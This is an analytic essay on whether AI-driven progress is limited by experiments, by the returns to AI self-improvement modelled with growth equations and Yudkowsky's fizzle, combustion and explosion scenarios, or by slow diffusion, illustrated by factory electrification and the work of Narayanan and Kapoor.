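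Amodei also expects better drugs to need shorter trials. Many trials are large because the drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug, for example, extends life by only a few months. If a drug worked twice as well, researchers would need only about a quarter as many patients to detect its effect. But researchers testing a drug against ageing would have to wait for participants to grow old, unless someone found an early sign that reliably predicts how long they will live.

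### Luuk's simulated scientists

Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tried to put numbers on the dispute. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, simulated scientists who choose hypotheses from a pool and test them. A fraction r of the hypotheses would lead to progress. A scientist of intelligence β picks the best one with probability β and otherwise chooses at random, so the chance of picking a useful hypothesis is

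β + (1 − β)r

Suppose that 5% of hypotheses are useful, that an ordinary scientist has a β of 0.1 and that a superintelligent one has a β of 0.9. The superintelligence will find useful hypotheses faster by a factor of

0.905 / 0.145 ≈ 6.2

The factor cannot exceed 0.9/0.1 = 9, however hard the problem is. In Luuk's simulations it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9, and was smallest when there were no useless hypotheses to avoid. Even a scientist who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one. Better choices eliminate wasted tests but don't shorten the necessary ones. Luuk therefore expects an "explosion in slow motion", in which physical discoveries take a superintelligence months or years.

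The limit of nine depends on the β Luuk gave to ordinary scientists. If it were 0.01, the limit would be 90. More importantly, intelligence never makes a test quicker in the model, so the model can't represent the new techniques that Amodei's forecast depends on. Luuk acknowledges that it also leaves out discoveries by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results. The simulation is a good reason to doubt that an AI could invent advanced nanotechnology within days, but it doesn't conflict with a century of progress in biology in a decade.

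Luuk and *Think Twice* also draw different lessons from Einstein, who developed special relativity while working in a patent office. *Think Twice* presents this as a triumph of thought. Luuk points out that Archimedes may have been just as brilliant but could not have developed relativity without modern mathematics and nineteenth-century measurements of light. Physicists also needed experiments to find out which theories were right. They predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012, after engineers had built a large enough collider.

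### Yudkowsky's list, nineteen years later

Yudkowsky's 2007 MIRI essay listed feats that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and cures for obesity, cancer and ageing. These examples provide a rough test of whether thinking or experiment limits discovery.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude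 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Few people had expected the proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that an expert guided Claude through months of work before the proof, so Claude doesn't deserve all the credit. But nobody had to wait for laboratory results. Mathematicians will need much longer to understand the proof, since written versions of it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

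Obesity treatment has also progressed, but through drugs such as semaglutide, which grew out of decades of ordinary research on a gut hormone. Nobody has cured cancer or ageing. Kelly would predict this pattern, in which AI succeeded first on the problem that needed no experiments.

The missing cures are weak evidence, though. Models that can prove such theorems have existed only for months, and a cancer drug that one of them designed this autumn would probably not have reached a patient yet. Amodei expects AI to eliminate most cancer within about a decade of becoming powerful enough, so he would not expect a cure yet either. The absence of cures counts only against people who expected them within days or weeks.

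### What followed AlphaFold

Yudkowsky did describe something that fast in his 2007 talk, in which an AI went from solving protein folding to full nanotechnology in a few days. Part of this has happened. By the end of 2020, AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, could predict the shapes of most proteins from their chemical sequences, and its predictions were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

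Biologists now use these predictions to interpret experiments and look for drugs. Six years later, nobody has made the tiny self-assembling machines in Yudkowsky's scenario. This doesn't refute him, because AlphaFold isn't a general intelligence and couldn't have tried to make them, but it does show that predicting how proteins fold was only one of the missing steps. Biologists can't tell from a protein's shape everything it will do in a crowded cell, and such a machine needs many new proteins that work together.

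AlphaFold also depended on both thinking and experiment. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over half a century, often spending months or years on a single protein. Kelly could argue that the program succeeded because other people had already done the experiments. His opponents could reply that biologists had the same data but couldn't make such predictions, and that AlphaFold has saved them an enormous number of experiments. Both claims are true, and they suggest that greater intelligence helps most where plenty of good data already exists.

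### Proofs and proteins in 2026

Recent work on designing proteins allows a more direct comparison with mathematics. In November 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Its GPT-6.2 model designed small proteins, each meant to stick to one of five target proteins, which is often the first step towards a drug. Specialised models then supplied the chemical sequences and chose which designs to test.

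Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (about 11%) bound their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, compared the 11% with the 19% that the specialised program RFdiffusion achieved in its original paper, though the two figures come from separate experiments. GPT-6 models did better at altering existing proteins. When they redesigned the binding regions of six small antibodies, 128 of the 182 new versions bound.

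In mathematics, a computer can check a proof of 17 million lines in about a day. In biology, neither GPT-6.2 nor the specialised models could tell in advance which nine out of ten designs would fail, so somebody had to make and test them. But a low success rate isn't much of an obstacle if a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design has a 10.9% chance of working, the chance that at least one in a batch of 26 works is

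1 − 0.891²⁶ ≈ 95%

and the batch takes a single round. The slower work comes afterwards, when researchers have to find out whether a protein that binds its target is safe and helps patients.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up formal and theoretical subjects first, because programs such as Lean have made results in those subjects easy to check. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that in most uses of machine learning, making a prediction takes more resources than checking it, while in science the checking takes more. It concludes that systems that make experiments or simulations faster and more accurate will achieve more than AI agents that only string together existing tools.

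The gap between mathematics and biology may have another explanation. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. If so, today's models may simply be worse at biology, and better ones would catch up without any change in laboratories. RFdiffusion's higher success rate suggests that a better program can get more successes from the same number of tests, so the models' weakness at biology may be part of the explanation.

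### A longer queue for the laboratory

If AI speeds up thinking but not testing, untested ideas should pile up, and there is some sign that they have. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. On average, they thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work faster by a factor of

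40 / 33 ≈ 1.2

which is useful but nowhere near tenfold.

A growing backlog of untested ideas doesn't prove that discovery is stuck, because scientists with more ideas to choose from can test the most promising ones and may discover more. The survey also relied on scientists' own impressions. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do very well (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026).

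Scientists may also be using AI mostly for reading and writing. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that these tasks accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Nearly all survey respondents still expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. *Scaling Science* (2026) proposes that AI should help manage the queue of ideas waiting to be tested, by choosing which test to use as well as which idea to test. A quick, rough test could then weed out most ideas before anyone ran a slow, accurate one.

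### Eighteen times as many researchers

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found a longer-running problem in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their most famous example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. The number needed had therefore grown by about 7% a year, since

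1.07⁴³ ≈ 18

Each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as before. Bloom and his co-authors found similar declines in research on crops and medicine, and in the American economy as a whole.

People who doubt that intelligence is the bottleneck cite the paper because it shows that progress didn't speed up despite far more research effort. If discoveries keep getting harder, a huge population of AI researchers might also achieve less than its size suggests. Supporters of the intelligence-first view cite the same figures because progress continued only while research effort kept growing. The number of human researchers can't grow by 7% a year forever, but the number of AI researchers could grow much faster. Supporters can add that the paper studies the effect of more researchers, so it doesn't show what smarter ones would achieve.

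The decline in research productivity also depends partly on how we measure progress. Bloom and his co-authors treated each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip as the same amount of progress, but a doubling in 2014 added vastly more transistors than one in 1971. Measured by transistors added, each researcher achieved far more in 2014 than in 1971.

The figures also don't show whether thinking or experiment had become the harder part. The economists estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. A chipmaker that spends more on equipment for making and testing experimental chips therefore appears to have hired more researchers, even if nobody there is doing any more thinking.

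## Whether greater intelligence can keep raising itself

AI research should get harder as people use up the easy ideas, like other research, but a better AI model can help design its successor. If each gain in intelligence is enough to produce the next, intelligence differs in kind from other inventions, and it makes sense to compare smarter machines to the rise of humans. But if the next gain takes more research ability than the last one added, intelligence is one input among several, and more of it helps only until another input runs short.

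### Yudkowsky's nuclear pile

Good had called an intelligence explosion unquestionable. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated it as an open question about returns on investment. A mind invests thought in building a faster, larger or better-designed mind, and the question is whether the extra thinking it gains is enough to produce the next improvement.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Fermi's pile k reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

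The doubling took minutes only because a few of the neutrons come out late. If the neutrons that come out immediately had alone produced a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the same return can be manageable or disastrous, depending on how long each round takes.

Yudkowsky described three possible futures for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more work, so millions of copies of John von Neumann achieve little more than one.
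- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** An AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of more computers, and improves enormously before anyone could build a new chip factory.

He defended the idea of an intelligence explosion partly with evidence from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently didn't become drastically harder to improve as they got better. He admitted that this argument was greatly oversimplified. It is also based on natural selection, and the steps that are hard for natural selection may differ from those that are hard for an engineer.

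His other argument was that people have never been able to spend the profits of farming, science or computing on faster or larger brains, whereas an AI could. Suppose that chips double in speed every 18 months, and that the engineers who design them start to run on those chips. The next doubling takes the faster engineers 9 months and the one after that 4.5 months. The total time for all future doublings is

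18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months

Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen literally. He thought it showed that progress would speed up, unless chips happened to become much harder to improve just as AIs began to design them.

### The growth equation

Chips have been getting harder to improve all along, as the rising number of researchers shows. To find out whether faster researchers could outrun the difficulty, economists use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Both Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, apply it to AI:

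dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising.
- R is the amount of research.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall scale.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as much research makes progress only twice as fast.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, each 1% improvement is as easy as the one before.

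Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed number of human researchers, g falls as A rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that A measures how efficiently it uses them. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to

A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

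Growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times technology doubles each time the total amount of research doubles.

The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year and no work is duplicated (λ = 1). Each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Returns of 2 (β = 0.5) | Returns of 1 (β = 1) | Returns of 0.67 (β = 1.5) |
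|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| 3rd | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| 5th | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 12 | 272 |
| First ten together | 40 | 120 | 898 |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. That takes a little over three years with returns of 2, ten years with returns of 1, and 75 years with returns of 0.67. With returns of 2, the equation reaches infinity after 41 months, so it must stop describing the real world before then.

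An explosion is still possible even if ideas get harder to find, since that happens in all three columns. Chips are an example. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. That implies returns of about 5. People cite these figures to show that research is becoming less productive, but the figures also suggest that researchers who ran on the chips they were improving could have sped up, if nothing else had held them back.

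### Hanson, Naam and Chollet

Yudkowsky roughly attributed the combustion scenario to Hanson, who thinks progress comes mostly from many small innovations spread across the economy. On this view, no single AI can contribute more than a tiny share of that progress, so none can get far ahead of the rest. Hanson still expected dramatic change, with the world economy doubling in a month to a year.

The history of AI partly supports this. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of the improvement in algorithms to many small changes. But these changes don't have to come from many organisations. A company that could run a million copies of a good AI researcher might find a large share of them itself.

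Naam objects that self-improvement already exists and hasn't led to runaway growth. Intel used its chips to design better chips, but in a passage that Vinding quotes, Naam points out that the percentage growth of Intel, Google and most other large technology companies has slowed as they have got bigger. He argues that positive feedback is powerful, but that negative feedback usually appears as well and slows growth.

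*Sustained Strong Recursion* answers the Intel example by imagining that Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. They would presumably take longer to design the next chip, but the slowdown would be far smaller than the difference in computer speed, because their brains would work as fast as before. If so, Intel's loop was weak because most of the thinking took place outside it, in the engineers' brains. An AI that also did this thinking would be a much stronger test.

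Naam also gave a numerical argument, which the essayist Gwern quotes. Many problems in chemistry need at least four times as much computing when they double in size. If the difficulty of designing minds grows the same way, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only 70% as intelligent as itself.

The 70% doesn't follow. If the team has an intelligence of 1 and can build a mind of 2, a designer with twice the ability should manage a mind √2 times as intelligent as that in the same time, or 2.83. But repeating the calculation supports his conclusion. The successive minds have intelligences of

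1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, ...

and they never pass 4. A team can therefore build something smarter than itself and still not start an explosion. It all depends on whether designing minds really gets harder as quickly as Naam supposed, and chemistry can't tell us that.

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, made a more basic objection in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving the brain alone cannot raise it indefinitely, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt cannot increase a factory's output. Children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities. He thought our surroundings limit us more than our brains do, and that civilisation has been improving its own abilities for centuries at a roughly steady pace.

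In a reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky agreed that any mind needs some experience but denied that it must need a lot. His best example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Within three days it was far better than any human player. He added that a chimpanzee's abilities also depend on its surroundings, yet humans still became much more capable. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be about 50 times as fast, because they would still have to wait for computers.

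Go is an easy case because its rules are fixed and the program can instantly tell who won. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without human culture where it can test its own ideas quickly and easily. Much of AI research is more like Go than raising a child is, because researchers can run a new program and measure how well it does. Chollet's objection is therefore stronger against a machine meant to master everything than against one that gets better at designing AI.

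### Thorstad's doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach human-level intelligence, but doubts that it would then grow explosively for long enough to leave people far behind. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He compares it to a 1960 forecast that extended the trend in population growth and predicted that the number of people, now a little over 8 billion, would be infinite by 2026.

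Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars they spent on research. By the 2000s, they won approval for fewer than one. Thorstad argues that even a slight fall in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop any rapid growth.

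The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer produces proportionately more intelligent machines. His evidence was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but could not have designed a computer. This is a good answer, since one early success doesn't show whether later ones will be as easy.

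Thorstad's last argument is that computing power has grown exponentially while computers' performance has improved only linearly. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of Elo points. Ord points out that this depends on the scale. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so chess programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Better algorithms also help. Yudkowsky notes that the program Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while using about a fifth as much computing power.

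Some measures of performance don't have this problem, and Thorstad cites similar results for weather forecasts and the search for oil. His objections are most convincing against claims of growth that continues through many thousandfold increases. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophers' criticism, agrees that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but concludes that self-improvement could plausibly change AI models' capabilities within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

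### An estimate close to one

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, tried to measure the returns to AI research in October 2026. One weakness of the standard equation is that it treats researchers as interchangeable. If R is large enough, a crowd of first-year students does better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separated two kinds of improvement:

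- **Efficiency** is how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power, on tasks it can already perform.
- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all.

In this model, AI progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of chips and a fixed human staff only if the returns on both efficiency and capability are above 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability does, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers does not grow.

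For efficiency, Tadepalli estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the number of researchers at the leading companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4. The returns are the ratio of the two growth rates, measured in logarithms:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

For capability, Tadepalli used measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculated that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needed people, and attributed slightly under half of the growth to better software. This gave returns of 3.45.

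Both figures are above 1, but neither is precise. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, the returns on efficiency were above 1 in 56% of cases and the returns on capability in 85%. Both were above 1 in 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges used in the study.

An efficiency estimate of 1.07 does little to settle whether greater intelligence can keep raising itself, because its 95% range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The main difficulty is measuring how fast AI becomes more efficient. One of Tadepalli's sources estimates a 3.2-fold gain each year, while another implies a gain of only about 9% a year after excluding improvements that depend on model size. Earlier estimates of the returns range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models.

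It would also be hard to tell by watching progress whether returns are just above 1, in which case progress speeds up without limit in the long run, or just below 1, in which case it keeps slowing down. Suppose again that the first doubling takes a year and that λ is 1. Ten doublings take about 8 years with returns of 1.07 and 13 years with returns of 0.93. After two or three doublings, the difference would be only a few months, and hiring more people or buying more chips could easily hide it.

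Tadepalli's model also leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, a need that could make an explosion less likely. It represents an AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency, though such an AI could make an explosion more likely. Tadepalli thinks a different model would be necessary if AI could do all the research.

### How growth may level off

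The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but AI improves in steps. Researchers train a model, use it to help design the next one, and then train that. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement. A finite number of improvements can't add up to infinity, however large they are. Progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, as it does for Yudkowsky's engineers.

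Suppose that no generation of those engineers' chips can take less than three months. The doublings then take

18, 9, 4.5, 3, 3, 3, ... months

From the fourth doubling on, chips become 16 times as fast every year. This is very fast exponential growth, but its rate no longer rises.

Ord thinks a limit like this is likely. Improving the software around a model may take seconds and training a better model takes months, while replacing the machines that print today's chips could take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out soon unless the slower ones advance too.

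If the generation time has a lower limit, Ord suggests, an explosion might pass through several phases. Growth would begin at the pace human researchers can sustain, then accelerate as AI took over more of the research and the generation time fell. Once the generation time reached its limit, growth would become steady again at a much higher rate, then slow as AI approached a ceiling. That ceiling could be well below the best possible mind. For example, the available training data might not contain enough about some subjects, or neural networks might be a poor design compared with one nobody has thought of yet.

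Ord also shows that nobody can prove from measurements over a limited period whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on what happens later. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even a one-time tenfold speedup in research from AI would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Speed-ups inside AI companies

There is now some direct evidence of the feedback loop. Tadepalli notes that AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, report that AI has sped up their own research. But each company publishes different statistics, and it isn't clear which matter most for predicting an intelligence explosion.

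This is stronger evidence of self-improvement than the Intel example, but it doesn't show that the returns are above 1. Growth speeds up when AI takes over work from people, whatever the returns are. Suppose that AI's help made progress twice as fast. If the returns were 0.67, each further doubling of the technology would take 41% longer than the last, and two doublings would use up the whole gain, because

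1.41 × 1.41 ≈ 2

It would be stronger evidence if the pace kept rising while the number of researchers and chips stayed the same, but no leading AI company is likely to hold those numbers fixed on purpose.

### Chips, money and algorithms

AI models run on chips, which are a technology, so the loop might be a case of technology driving intelligence. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth in effective computing power into three parts. Each year, better hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing for the same money, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computing. Multiplied together, these give

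1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

or roughly tenfold growth a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45% of the growth, spending for 38% and better hardware for only 17%. Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate for algorithms, sixfold a year, which would raise their share to 58%.

These shares are rough because all three estimates are uncertain. The parts also overlap. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments on computers, so some of the apparent gain from ideas may depend on having enough chips to test them.

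Algorithms are not purely a matter of intelligence either, since they are techniques and count as technology once somebody has written them down. Chips, algorithms and the minds that improve them all belong to the same loop. Supporters of the intelligence-first view can accept that, because they have always said that technology would be the means of raising intelligence. A better test of the two views is what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. If AI progress kept accelerating, that would show that better thinking can make up for a lack of better tools. If it slowed down, that would show that the pace depends on factories, power stations and the money to build them.

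AI can also help to make better chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a feedback loop in which AI does all the mental work of research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. If the returns to chip research are still near 5, this loop could accelerate more than the software loop. But it is much slower, because a new generation of chips may need a new factory, which costs billions of dollars and usually takes years to build. Chips may also have little room left to improve, since Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best ones are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

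## How quickly new capability changes economies and institutions

Adoption, like chip factories, is a source of delay. New technologies change how people live only after somebody has turned them into products and many people have rearranged their work around those products. Economists call this spread into ordinary use diffusion. If it still takes decades, a machine much cleverer than any human could exist for years before most workplaces looked very different.

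In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps in technological change. Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns it into something people can use. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use it, and diffusion is the wider process in which society adjusts to it. Jotwell, where legal scholars review new work, gives an example from law. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool.

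Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay give each stage its own measure and its own obstacles:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much it helps users | Making the product reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
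| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and customs |

A model that passes the bar exam does well on the first measure, but this is weak evidence about the others because lawyers' work differs from answering exam questions.

### A motor for every machine

The best-known case of slow diffusion is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David used in a 1990 paper to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London soon had power stations. But a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's account of David's argument. Electric motors then supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

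A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked several floors around the engine and put machines where the shafts could reach them. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how electric motors on individual machines replaced this system between 1880 and 1930.

At first, many owners left most of the factory as it was and used each motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines, which engineers called group drive. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Owners could then line machines up in the order of the work, on a single floor, in a lighter building that had no heavy shafts to support. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest.

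David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that factories were slow to electrify mainly because scrapping old plants that still worked didn't pay. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914–17, when regional utilities, which had largely escaped regulation by town governments, began to charge much less. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

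Productivity rose with it. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5% a year, for a total gain of 76% over the decade:

1.058¹⁰ ≈ 1.76

Thirteen of the fourteen main groups of industries sped up, so the surge didn't come from a few lucky products.

David and Wright think the productivity surge came from changes in the labor market together with electrification. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer in their jobs.

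Cleverer engineers might have designed better factories in 1900, but owners would still have had old ones that worked well enough. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence sets the pace of change. The 1920s fit that view less well. Once electric power was cheap and firms were building new plants, most of the gains came within about ten years, which shows that a long delay can end abruptly.

### More's objection to Vinge

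The same argument was made about superhuman minds long before language models existed. In 1998, Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collected comments on Vinge's prediction. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 replied, including the transhumanist philosopher Max More.

Max More hoped to become superintelligent himself, but he doubted that superintelligence would transform the world overnight. He argued that a superhuman mind would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to get anything done, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, as they redesigned their procedures around the technology. He expected progress to surge, but saw no reason why all the old rules should stop applying within days or even years.

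Vinge's answer to More was thin. In *Singularity*, a message from the email debate that followed, Finney (1998) quotes Hanson's complaint that Vinge had only referred More to a reply he had written to Bostrom. In that reply, Vinge pointed out that people were building devices to run simulations faster. Faster simulations help with the worry that testing ideas takes too long, but a company that has simulated a new factory still has to borrow the money and build it.

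More's argument for slow change is strongest when there are only one or a few machines. He accepted that millions of very fast minds working together would bring impressively quick improvements. That may have seemed a distant possibility in 1998, but companies can now copy a capable model, so a shortage of such minds is a weaker reason to expect slow change than it was then. His point about money and cooperation still holds.

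### Releasing a product is not diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face the same delays as electricity. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the spread of AI should be judged by how much people use it and for what. Many people think AI is spreading at record speed because hundreds of millions of people can use a new model on the day of its release. But almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

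That example also supports the other side. Use of thinking models rose dramatically in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and had ChatGPT choose the model automatically. The better product let millions of people use these models without changing their habits. Air traffic control is a stronger example for Narayanan and Kapoor. It still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the problems this causes, and an app update can't fix them.

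In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) put more weight on reliability. Suppose two AI agents each complete 70% of the tasks in a benchmark. The first always succeeds at the same 70%, so a company can let it do those tasks alone and keep people on the rest. The second fails unpredictably on 30% of tasks, so it can't safely work alone. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

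He also used software engineering, where AI has spread fastest, to explain why more capable models need not replace workers. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the job. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI cut the coding time to nothing, an engineer could do

1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

times as much work. This limit holds only as long as AI can't do much of the other two-thirds. Planning and testing are also mental work, and nothing in the talk rules out that models will learn to do them reliably. Taking responsibility is different, because a customer may want a person or a company to sue.

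Narayanan's other example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists have taken up AI enthusiastically, and there are now more of them, partly because people order more scans when each one is quicker and cheaper to read.

Narayanan thinks his framework is right unless there is a break with the past, for instance because AI begins to improve itself. He and Kapoor had already admitted in a note to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if self-improvement succeeded. Their forecast of slow change is therefore not evidence that no such break will happen.

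### A hundred times the intelligence, twice the output

Even with no delay at all, a huge supply of intelligence might raise output only modestly. Suppose that an economy needs two inputs that must work together. Let x be the amount of intelligence and y the amount of everything else, such as land, energy, machines and hands. One simple formula for output is

2 / (1/x + 1/y)

When x and y are both 1, output is 1. If intelligence rises to 100 and nothing else changes, output is

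2 / (0.01 + 1) ≈ 1.98

and it can never reach 2. This is the same arithmetic as for a research project in which thinking takes half the time.

The result depends entirely on the assumption that neither input can replace the other. If they were perfect substitutes, as two brands of petrol nearly are, output would be the average of the two inputs. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Intelligence (x) | Everything else (y) | Output if they must work together | Output if either can replace the other |
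|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.92 | 51 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If inputs must work together and intelligence is already plentiful, doubling everything else nearly doubles output. Another 1% of intelligence would add only about 0.01% to output. In such an economy, the owners of land, power stations and permits would have the most bargaining power.

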